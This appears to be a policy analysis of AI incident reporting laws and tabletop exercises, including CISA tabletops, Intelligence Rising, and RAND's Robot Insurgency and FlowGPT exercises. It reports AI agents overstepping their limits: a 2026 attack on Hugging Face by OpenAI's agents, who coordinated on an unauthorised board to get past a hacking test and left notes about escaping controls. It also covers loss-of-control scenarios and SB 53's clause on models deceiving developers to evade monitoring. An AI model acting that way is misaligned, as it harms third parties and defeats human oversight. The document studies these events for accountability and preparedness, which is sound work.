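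Joseph Lucas, who works on AI security and took part in one of the tabletops, thought CISA had run it well but was trying to solve too broad a problem. He argues in *Thoughts* that "information sharing" covers many types of information and many pairs of sender and receiver. Organisers should find out what information each party lacks and what would get another party to supply it. They might discover that companies already have enough channels but stay quiet because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits.

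The members of a single partnership can also be one another's customers, suppliers and competitors. Government agencies differ too, and a company may be happy to tell the Department of Defense something it would hesitate to tell the Department of Justice. Lucas could think of situations in which he would contact any of the organisations present, but found it hard to define one protocol for notifying them all at once.

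The playbook addresses part of this criticism. Its checklists break "information" down into particular facts, and its labels let a company tell one recipient without telling its rivals. It does much less about incentives. A developer that reports a weakness in its model may lose customers, while most of the benefit goes to others. The electricity industry has addressed a similar worry by keeping the E-ISAC separate from the NERC staff who enforce the rules, so a utility can ask for help without reporting itself to the people who might fine it. CISA is not mainly a regulator, which helps, but companies may still wonder who else will see their reports.

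Lucas also doubted that AI incidents differ much from ordinary cyber incidents. He sees AI as a technique that hospitals, banks and security teams will absorb into their own existing procedures. A hypothetical case suggests he is largely right about deployers but less so about developers.

Suppose an American utility uses an AI tool to advise its control room on which power lines to switch off for repairs. A supplier built the tool on a developer's model. In the first inject, staff notice strange advice and find that someone has tampered with the latest update. In the second, the supplier learns that two other utilities have the same problem, but its contracts forbid it to name them. In the third, the developer discovers that the attacker practised on its model through a stolen customer account.

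If the attack compromised a control system that NERC's standards cover, the utility must notify the E-ISAC and CISA within an hour of deciding that the incident is reportable. That duty applies whether or not the system contains AI, as Lucas would expect. It may not apply if the tool runs on an office computer and only gives advice. The standards also require utilities buying important systems to plan for warnings from suppliers, but they do not bind the suppliers, whose only obligations are in their contracts.

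The developer is outside the electricity sector's arrangements. It may be the only company that can see the stolen account and check whether the attacker also targeted hospitals or banks. Under the playbook, it can tell CISA, which could warn all three utilities without naming the source. But it can also close the account and say nothing, and the records that could help identify the attacker would then stay with the developer. In an exercise on uncontrolled AI agents, RAND rehearsed the problem of identifying an attacker.

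### What companies now have to report

Since the playbook appeared, legislators have made some AI incident reports compulsory. The main American laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Article 73 of the EU's AI Act instead covers providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that helps control an electricity network or decide who gets a loan.

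| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Who receives the report? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state's Department of Financial Services | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
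| How soon? | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| From when? | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably later in practice |

In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its original date. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so few providers are likely to have to report incidents under Article 73 before December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents without undue delay.

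Article 73 also protects evidence more than the American laws do. A provider must investigate the incident, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is similar to the grid's rule on preserving data. The restriction matters for AI because a developer's natural response to a faulty model is to replace it.

These duties establish who must report and who can demand an account, but only for certain harms. As enacted, SB 53 requires a report on stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also requires a report on harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even without an injury, a developer must report when a model deceives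 it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The invented attack on the three utilities would probably fall outside all of these categories if the staff spotted the bad advice in time. An episode like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might also fall outside at least the loss-of-control category, which requires death or injury. Other companies would benefit most from advance warning about near misses, but for AI developers, reporting them remains largely voluntary under the playbook. High thresholds serve a purpose, because if companies had to report every odd output from every model, a state office would soon stop reading the reports, and companies might stop looking for problems.

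California exempts companies' reports from its public records law and is due to publish only anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. A deployer that lost money because of a faulty model therefore could not use a public records request to get the developer's report for a lawsuit. The California Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million. The money goes to the state in both cases, so it does not compensate those harmed.

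### The 2015 law that protects companies that share

Voluntary sharing depends partly on another American law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing technical information about a cyber threat if they follow the law's procedures, which include removing unrelated personal information. Competitors can exchange such information without breaking antitrust law. The public can't obtain it through freedom of information requests, and regulators may not use it to act against a company's lawful activities. The playbook cites these protections as a reason for companies to share information.

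The protection covers only the sharing of information. If the supplier in the invented case told CISA about the tampered update, the utilities could not sue it for doing so, but they could still sue it for shipping the update if they could prove their case with evidence from elsewhere. The law was also written for attacks, so a developer that wants to warn others that its agents sometimes ignore spending limits might struggle to show that the warning counts as information about a cyber threat. If it could not show this, the protection would not apply.

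The law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November in a temporary funding law, and early in 2026 extended it to 30 September 2026. Information that companies shared while the law was in force keeps its protection. Anything they share after 30 September 2026 is protected only if Congress has renewed the law again, so a company's lawyers have to check whether it has before they approve a report to CISA. It is better to check before an incident begins, because one can spread within hours.

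## Intelligence Rising: a wargame of competition between AI developers

In Intelligence Rising, teams playing governments and AI companies compete to build the most powerful AI, and they can keep some of their moves secret. Its designers call it a tabletop exercise, but the competition makes it a wargame. In CISA's tabletop exercises, nobody stood to win or lose, so they could not reproduce a developer's temptation to keep quiet about a weakness in its model.

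Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea for the game after joining a three-person role play about the future of AI in 2017. The role play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. The fullest account of how people play the game is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), first released in October 2024.

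### How a game runs

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard (military), soft (influence) and cyber. It also has "AI talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power.

A round takes about half an hour and represents two years. According to the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the teams negotiate, and then each chooses two actions, at least one of them public. An action can be almost anything within the team's powers, from lobbying to a military attack. Every team must also assign all its talent to research or to developing products and capabilities. The teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then decides and narrates the outcome.

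Dice decide much of the game, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version in which a project gets one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with three dice has a 1 − (2/3)³ chance of succeeding, or about 70 percent. Developing an early language model earns a team another unit of talent, which would give its next project four dice and about an 80 percent chance.

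Teams do research to advance through four levels of technology and unlock rewards. Automated propaganda, for example, adds a point of soft power. New uses of AI also have harmful side effects, called "concerns", which lower a global stability score shared by all teams unless somebody deals with them. The score starts at 7 out of 10 and often falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

A game usually lasts four to six rounds. A team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a "transformative" technology, such as an artificial general intelligence that pursues goals by itself. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if somebody develops a transformative technology without enough safety work. A dice roll typically decides whether the finished system is safe. Several teams often finish on the last turn. Each then rolls separately,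 and a single unsafe system makes everyone lose. If two systems each had an 80 percent chance of being safe, both would be safe only 64 percent of the time.

Much still depends on the facilitator, because no rulebook can cover every action players invent. When the American government tries to nationalise a company, for instance, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. Facilitators varied in how they handled nationalisation and how they judged the safety of a finished system.

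### The 43 games and the people who ran them

The 2024 findings come from 43 games, played for almost 200 hours in total between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student groups and insurers, arranged the other 38, four of which were for AI companies. No category covers government departments, although three games come under "other". In at least ten games, most of the players already worked in AI development or governance.

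Records of the games are sparse. Facilitators were supposed to complete a form after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. To prepare the paper, three facilitators reread their own notes, listed the patterns they remembered and grouped them in a joint session led by a fourth author, who had not run any of the games. The paper therefore describes things as happening "often" or "in most games" and seldom gives a count.

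All three facilitators helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that this may have influenced the direction of the stories, and that the three shared lessons between games, so their memories are not independent. They also disclose that facilitators received a fixed rate for games with paying clients, though they often waived it, and that roughly half the games were unpaid. The detailed breakdown lists 22 paid workshops and 17 free ones, which add up to 39 group games, not the 38 reported. The Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, funded the research at first, and a private donor funded it later.

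The game's purpose is probably a bigger problem than the fees. One of CSER's stated aims is to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams and students. A designer with that aim has little reason to write an uneventful scenario in which existing institutions cope. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity set up in 2022 to oversee the game, also works alongside AI companies. In June 2026 it presented a different game, Science 2030, with Google DeepMind and a British government research agency, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026). There is no sign that such ties softened the earlier findings, which are unflattering to companies.

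### What players chose and what the rules made likely

In the facilitators' account, companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important AI safety was, then cut corners on it near the end of the game. Teams stole one another's research in nearly every game, and most condemned in public what they did in private. Governments were still reacting to one problem when companies created the next. When one side was about to win, the other sometimes attacked it. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and teams commonly broke the agreements they made.

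Some of this is behaviour, and some of it follows from how the designers built the game.

| Pattern | What the rules contributed | What players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | Success brings more talent, and a safe transformative system wins the game | They put most of their talent into capabilities and left safety research until late |
| Governments act too late | The designers made companies pull ahead unless governments act early | Some still worked on misinformation while companies pursued transformative AI |
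| Teams break treaties | The facilitator may ask each signatory in secret whether it wants to defect | At least one usually does |
| Chinese companies side with their government | Nationalisation is harder for the American team | The two Chinese teams planned together without being told to |
| Nobody delays deployment | A competitor may win first, and the session is almost over | Teams went ahead although the facilitator nearly always offered them a delay |

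The finding about governments is the weakest evidence, because the designers intended that result. A minister can learn from the game what falling behind would feel like, but that isn't evidence that ministers will fall behind. The secret question about treaties is also a problem, because it reminds each team that cheating is possible just when the team has a few minutes left to win.

The race itself is harder to dismiss as a product of the game's rules. Before the designers added formal victory conditions in 2020, Avin and colleagues had already seen players put everything they could into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved harmful. Those players also had talent to spend each turn, which encouraged them to invest, but they raced without the promise of a win. A simpler experiment supports this. Pairs of participants ran competing companies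 and could develop their technology safely or unsafely, with no facilitator to invent consequences. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led participants to develop unsafely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a similar race with language models as the players.

No team ever delayed deploying a transformative system because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the arguments for caution well and some groups had agreed to pause development at an earlier stage. A player who waits in the last half-hour gives up a possible victory and gets nothing for it afterwards. A real company would still have to face customers, employees and courts the following year, so it would probably be less reckless than the players were.

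### Who could call a company to account

In one example in the paper, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. The first of the five questions, about duty, is clearly answered here because the company accepted the duty in writing. Without a treaty, it has only the duties that a government team thinks to impose. Governments can use soft power to pass laws, including rules for auditing AI developers, but players rarely prioritized audits.

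It is much less clear who can demand an account. No team plays a regulator, a court, a parliament or the public. Congress and the courts appear as dice rolls that can stop the American government from taking over a company such as Microsoft, but nobody plays a judge who could make the company explain itself. The public has a little more power over the government. Every second turn, a dice roll decides the American election, taking into account factors such as unemployment and the state of the economy. Voters can therefore remove a president who handled AI badly, but not the head of a company.

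Earlier versions had more kinds of player, including campaign groups, academics and the United Nations. The designers found that players who could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern it had few useful actions and seldom changed the outcome. It was reasonable to leave them out of a four-hour game about a race, but the finding is weaker evidence that such bodies would not matter in reality, because the facilitator decides how much they can do in the game. For example, a court order to stop using a model would change the game a great deal if the facilitator ruled that the company had to obey it.

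Only Microsoft and the facilitator have evidence of the breach. Other teams have no right to inspect anything unless the players have created one, so they would have to hack the company or bribe its staff to get the evidence. Teams also don't have to prove what they find. A government that suspects a secret project can attack immediately, whereas a real government would need to persuade allies, judges or voters that the project existed. In the early free-form games, the facilitator revealed the hidden facts in the discussion at the end, when it was too late to act on them.

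The 2019 designers wanted to learn how far states would "pick up the tab" for harm caused by their leading companies. The later paper comes closest to answering this when it reports that companies close to transformative AI either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to share the cost. The scoring encourages this, because a company keeps the budget or power that a product earns, while the damage lowers a score shared by everyone. Teams could punish a cheat by attacking it, but the facilitators never saw military conflict improve the ending, and it doesn't compensate the people harmed by the product, who are not in the game.

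Microsoft's broken promise is therefore an accountability gap, even though the duty was written down. The designers left out the institutions that might have closed that gap, so the game is not evidence that those institutions would fail.

### What has changed since 2024

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. This made the experience stronger and kept the politics familiar to the end. To their surprise, the game's timetable proved closer to the actual pace than their forecasts, and progress has not slowed since 2024.

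The choice of companies held up less well. The designers had picked Microsoft mainly for its investment in OpenAI, and by 2024 they conceded that smaller firms were producing the best AI. By March 2025, teams could play as OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that the AI race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that events after the 2024 election were confirming this. In the games, agreements on AI often collapsed when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, while China was usually the steadier partner. But the players came mostly from Europe and North America. Even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, and many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. These patterns may reflect how such players imagine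 Republicans and Chinese officials as much as how either would behave.

Real institutions that the game leaves out have also begun to act. California, which has no team, now has its reporting law and its lawsuit against OpenAI. The lawsuit arose from an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that no government or company had chosen. The rules handle such an event poorly because they put most of the danger of an uncontrolled AI into the safety roll at the end, and treat earlier attacks as moves that a team chooses.

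### Why a company would avoid responsibility

The game remains useful for studying motives. Safety research takes talent away from building a more capable model, but everyone benefits from it because one unsafe system ruins the outcome for every player. Each company would therefore prefer that someone else do it. A company that has promised the government to be careful also has a reason to hide any research that breaks the promise. In the game, American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. The same incentives exist outside the game wherever safety work takes substantial resources and outsiders cannot see what a developer is doing, though the game doesn't measure how strong they are.

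Organisers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. They could add a fifth team with the power to inspect secret research and fine a company for breaking a treaty, then compare how often similar players cheat with and without that team. They could also make the companies play on for several rounds after deployment, so that a reckless winner faces the consequences. The designers made a similar change in 2023, when they added a "policy tree" based on research into governing advanced AI. The paper doesn't cover those games, so it doesn't show whether government players acted sooner when they had policies in front of them.

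## RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents

In Intelligence Rising, players lose control of AI mainly through a bad dice roll on the last turn. The Robot Insurgency exercise, run by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, begins after such a failure. Somebody or something has attacked driverless vehicles, drones and water and power systems, and people have died. The players must advise the President of the United States before they know who is responsible. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the after-action report, came out that October.

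### The Day After format

Robot Insurgency uses a version of RAND's older "Day After" method, which puts players into a crisis that has already started. Ten to 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a security crisis. A facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players represent their assigned departments' interests but don't have to imitate whoever holds the job.

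A session lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has two turns. In each turn, an expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The players then discuss options drawn up by their fictional staff and agree on what to recommend. The organisers write both turns in advance and nobody wins, so this is a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame. At the end, the players reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", or work out what could have prevented the crisis or made it less severe.

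Notetakers record the questions central to the discussion, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wanted ready. They also record needs that the discussion only implied. RAND analysts then compare the notes across runs to find what recurs. Because sessions are short, RAND can hold many. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours by October 2025, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND has also taken the format to European governments.

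Robot Insurgency had 50 players, made up of 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks. The fourth run had 11 of the officials and no analysts, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Four runs cannot show how a real Principals Committee would behave, but a concern that came up in every run at least mattered to both officials and analysts.

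### Why the players needed a culprit

The first turn takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. The briefing does not identify the attacker. The players' options include military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

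All four groups tried to work out who the most likely attacker was, and in particular whether China was involved, because the best response to one suspect ruled out the best response to another. Only the first two columns below come from the exercise. The third sets out what each finding would mean for the injured and bereaved.

| If the attacker was | Response the players favoured | Who could answer to the victims |
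|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to stop China acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | The Chinese state, which is largely immune from lawsuits in American courts |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | The terrorists, if anyone caught them, though they would probably have little money |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading | Nobody, until someone traced the agent to a developer or operator |

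The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China to help close down networks. Waiting for certainty would also be dangerous, since players in every run feared more attacks within days. Suppose the intelligence agencies put the chances at 40 percent for China, 35 percent for a rogue agent and 25 percent for terrorists. China would be the most likely attacker, but a military response against it would be a mistake six times out of ten. Such a mistake would also alienate a country whose help the players wanted.

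The players therefore looked for "no-regret" actions, which would be right whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. If the government isolates a data centre that turns out to be clean, however, its owner and customers still lose money. The players asked for estimates of the wider social and economic effects of emergency measures, but the report does not cover who would bear those losses. An electricity company that obeys a grid emergency order, by contrast, has a legal route to recovering its costs.

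In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted. Players in all four runs now wanted international cooperation, including with China, and suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis. They also wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Many thought that by this stage an effective response might be nearly impossible.

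The organisers told the players in the second turn that AI agents had carried out the attack, so the exercise could not test whether anyone would have worked this out. Knowing this may be enough for a President choosing between confronting China and contacting it, but a court would also need to know who trained the model, who set the agents running and whether either had ignored a warning. The scenario includes no information about who made the agents.

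### Tracing an agent and judging intent

The players noticed part of this problem. They wanted a reliable way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner, and a way to tell whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. They also wanted the government to be able to capture copies of a model and study them quickly. They needed this information to choose a response and persuade other countries to support it, but a claimant or prosecutor would need the same facts. Finding the owner gives them someone to sue or charge. Intent affects which law applies, because the main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the principal American law against hacking, require acting knowingly or intentionally.

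Both problems arose in a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and established that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but it did not know which model powered them. The following week, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An owner with more to hide, or one that had stopped monitoring its agents, might not have made such an announcement.

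The first public account also understated the attack's scale. An independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, not the one or two that earlier accounts had suggested. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to get past a hacking test.

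This is hard to classify as either an accident or an intentional attack, because the agents worked persistently towards breaking in but OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face. A government deciding whether to retaliate could probably treat it as an accident. A court would also have to consider whether the company was careless, since a company can be liable for carelessness without intending harm. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawmakers and lawyers have discussed using the anti-hacking law, consumer protection rules or new federal legislation against developers in such cases, but that existing law may offer no clear answer. According to a lawsuit filed over the attack, "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI says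 the suit has no merit.

Some responses that players discussed would make tracing harder. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. A pulse could destroy the agents' files and logs, which isolation might preserve. Some players also thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. It could also wreck evidence. Players asked for playbooks on shutting systems down, talking to the public and dealing with other countries, but not on preserving records. The electricity industry already has a rule on this for serious cyber incidents.

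Smith and colleagues planned to repeat the scenario with players who could analyse and attribute the attack quickly, which would show whether better attribution changes groups' decisions. The repeat would reveal more about accountability if the analysis also pointed to a particular American company, because the players would then have to decide whether to treat that company as a partner or a suspect.

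### What the players left out

The report contains nothing about developer liability, prosecution, compensation for victims, or who would answer to the families of the 26 people killed in the scenario. Players may have raised these subjects without it being recorded, since the notetakers were listening for issues, capabilities and playbooks that would help the government respond.

There are reasonable explanations. A committee meeting during an attack should concentrate on preventing more deaths, and lawsuits take years. The choice of players probably mattered too. RAND invited people from the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense (now the Department of War), State, Treasury and Commerce, but its list does not include the Justice Department, which would handle any federal prosecution.

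The format may also turn attention away from responsibility. RAND's researchers expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mostly through crises, so they study how to respond once a crisis has begun. Sean Lawson, who writes about cyber policy, objects to a similar habit among AI companies in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026). He argues that cyber policy has followed the same script for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics and only the aftermath moves Washington to act. Lawson is criticising the companies' rehearsals, not RAND's, and people can plan for a disaster without thinking it inevitable. Still, players who start after the attack have less reason to ask who should have acted before it. Backcasting helps with this, but only some groups did it.

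The players wanted manual backups and shutdown switches but did not assign the duties these would create. Some thought the switches would have to be physically built into machines. Somebody would have to pay for the switches, decide who may use them and require manufacturers to fit them. In two runs, backcasting players worried about the switches' effects on security and civil rights and doubted that the government could work with so many companies. Many of the machines might also come from abroad, where an American rule on switches may be harder to enforce.

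It is also unclear when a developer should raise the alarm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report by another RAND team, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. The report suggests that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who come forward.

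California's SB 53 has since created one such duty. Because the attack killed people, a frontier developer that recognised the agents as its own would probably have to report it to the state. The duty is little help if the developer does not recognise the agents, or if someone else has modified a freely downloadable model, since the original developer may have no way to monitor that copy.

The government would struggle to demand a full account from a company. The players recognised that the government has limited access to information about an AI's behaviour and would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks. They also noted that most people who can analyse a model work for AI companies, and some suggested a rapid partnership with the leading developers. This is sensible in an emergency, but the developer best able to explain the agents may be the one that built them, and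 officials who need its engineers' help may hesitate to threaten it with a subpoena.

Players faced a similar conflict in another scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in which an American company says it has built an artificial general intelligence and asks the government for direct support. Players in the six runs wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. That ability would be just as useful when a company claims its agents had nothing to do with an attack.

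Robot Insurgency could not test whether a company would cooperate, because all the players were playing the government. RAND has brought business and civil society into other games in the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games on economic disruption, including some of these. Adding a player as the developer's lawyer, with instructions to protect the company, would make it harder to assume that the company would cooperate.

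After the Hugging Face attack, much of the pressure came from officials outside the President's circle. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). An exercise confined to the National Security Council leaves these officials out, so the lack of discussion of liability there doesn't mean that nobody would pursue it.

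Attribution would also affect who pays. Many cyber insurance policies exclude attacks by foreign states, so if the government blamed China, a hospital might lose a payout it would have received for an attack by a rogue agent. A President could therefore name a culprit to justify a military response and also decide thousands of insurance claims, perhaps on evidence too secret for the claimants to see.

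### Viral Uplift and the accidental release

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis in which people misuse AI models to create new biological threats. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran this scenario ten times with a total of 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists, more than twice as many people as played Robot Insurgency.

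A finding that nobody meant to start a pandemic might discourage military retaliation, but several parties could still be at fault for the release. Someone may have made the virus deliberately and then carelessly let it escape. A developer may have released a model that gave useful help, and a laboratory or supplier may have missed a warning sign.

Two of the questions that divided players bear directly on accountability. The first was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Restricting models gives developers more responsibility for preventing misuse, while pursuing dangerous users leaves prevention mainly to police and intelligence agencies. In July 2026 the United States still had no compulsory federal framework requiring developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An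 Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). California requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but someone harmed by a model would still have to show that a poor assessment contributed to the harm.

The second was whether AI merely adds to what an attacker could already do or changes what is possible. The players needed an answer to judge the size of the threat. In court, this would be a question of causation, since judges commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a skilled biologist could have made the virus from published papers, a developer can argue that its model made no difference. A claimant would have a stronger case against the developer if someone with little training had made the virus and the logs showed the model solving one problem after another.

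The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Like the no-regret actions in Robot Insurgency, an early alarm would help whatever the cause, saving lives whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. It would not by itself identify who made the virus. The Commission thinks AI might help tell the three kinds of outbreak apart, but investigators would still need to connect a virus to a laboratory, a user and perhaps a model. Even if they did and a court held the developer liable, no company could pay for more than a small part of a pandemic, so patients, employers and taxpayers would still bear most of the cost.

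## The 2026 exercises with German, Dutch and French officials

The players in RAND's European exercises knew the developer well because their own government had funded it, whereas nobody in Robot Insurgency knew who had built the AI agents behind the attack. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir and colleagues published the findings on 1 July 2026.

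### The FlowGPT scenario

The three exercises were for senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 participants, who played members of a cabinet in the two-turn Day After format. In the first turn, criminals are carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer has the government's money and public support. In the second, a competitor releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety restrictions.

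Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussions but list seven. Four bear directly on accountability: when the attacks became a national crisis, how to manage risks that nobody could reliably evaluate, how to deal with a national champion, and how to prevent misuse of open-weight models. The others were protecting infrastructure, cooperating with allies and using the crisis to push through reforms. The summary combines the three sessions, so it does not show whether officials in one country found it harder than the others to act against the developer.

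The organisers wrote the state funding and the open-weight model into the scenario, so the exercises don't show how likely either is. They are better evidence of where experienced officials get stuck. The organisers also had some stake in the remedies. The UK AI Security Institute does the kind of testing the officials said they lacked. The scenario drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence on AI risk, and Stephen Clare, who co-wrote the RAND findings, was a lead writer of an earlier update in the same series (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Still, officials who had only the developer's word about a dangerous model would probably have wanted a second opinion whoever ran the exercise.

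### When attacks become a national crisis

The players had no agreed threshold at which AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine problem for cyber agencies and become a national crisis. They spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding.

Cybercrime makes this difficult because the damage is spread across many small attacks. Suppose FlowGPT helps criminals carry out 300 attacks in a week, each costing a small firm €20,000. The damage would total €6 million, but no single attack would concern a minister. No attack would reach a threshold set for individual incidents, and a threshold for the total would work only if somebody added up the reports. There may also be little time to argue, because in the fastest recent intrusions attackers began taking data a median of 72 minutes after getting in, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on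 AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026).

The threshold matters for accountability because it determines who must act. The victims and the cyber agency are responsible for the response below the threshold, and ministers take over above it. If nobody has set a threshold, the agency can say afterwards that it was waiting for ministers, and ministers can say that nobody told them the incident was serious.

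A threshold based on effects would probably work better than one based on AI's involvement. A hospital that has to turn away ambulances needs the same help whether or not a model wrote the malicious code, and finding out what part a model played could take weeks. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments stop ranking AI risks by predicted likelihood, because experts disagree too widely about it, and instead rate their own capabilities against a broad set of scenarios. Governments could also use these ratings to set the threshold at the point where attacks exceed what the responsible agencies can handle.

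A trigger could oblige the cabinet to meet once a number is reached but leave it free to meet earlier. Otherwise, ministers might wait for the number while everything else was going wrong. In the FlowGPT case, someone outside the cabinet should also be able to activate the trigger, because ministers who declare a crisis draw attention to their own investment.

### A government that judges its own investment

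The players could not independently check how dangerous FlowGPT was. They had to rely on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and that might be biased. The company whose conduct was in question therefore held the evidence and chose what to show. It may have been honest, but the players could not tell whether its assessments were accurate.

They also had reasons to prefer the convenient one. According to Shamir and colleagues, acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic damage of turning against a strategic asset. In Bovens's terms, the cabinet is the forum that questions the developer and judges its answers. But the cabinet had funded the developer and promoted it in public, and the minister who announced the funding may be among those judging it, so a finding against the company is also a finding against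 the cabinet.

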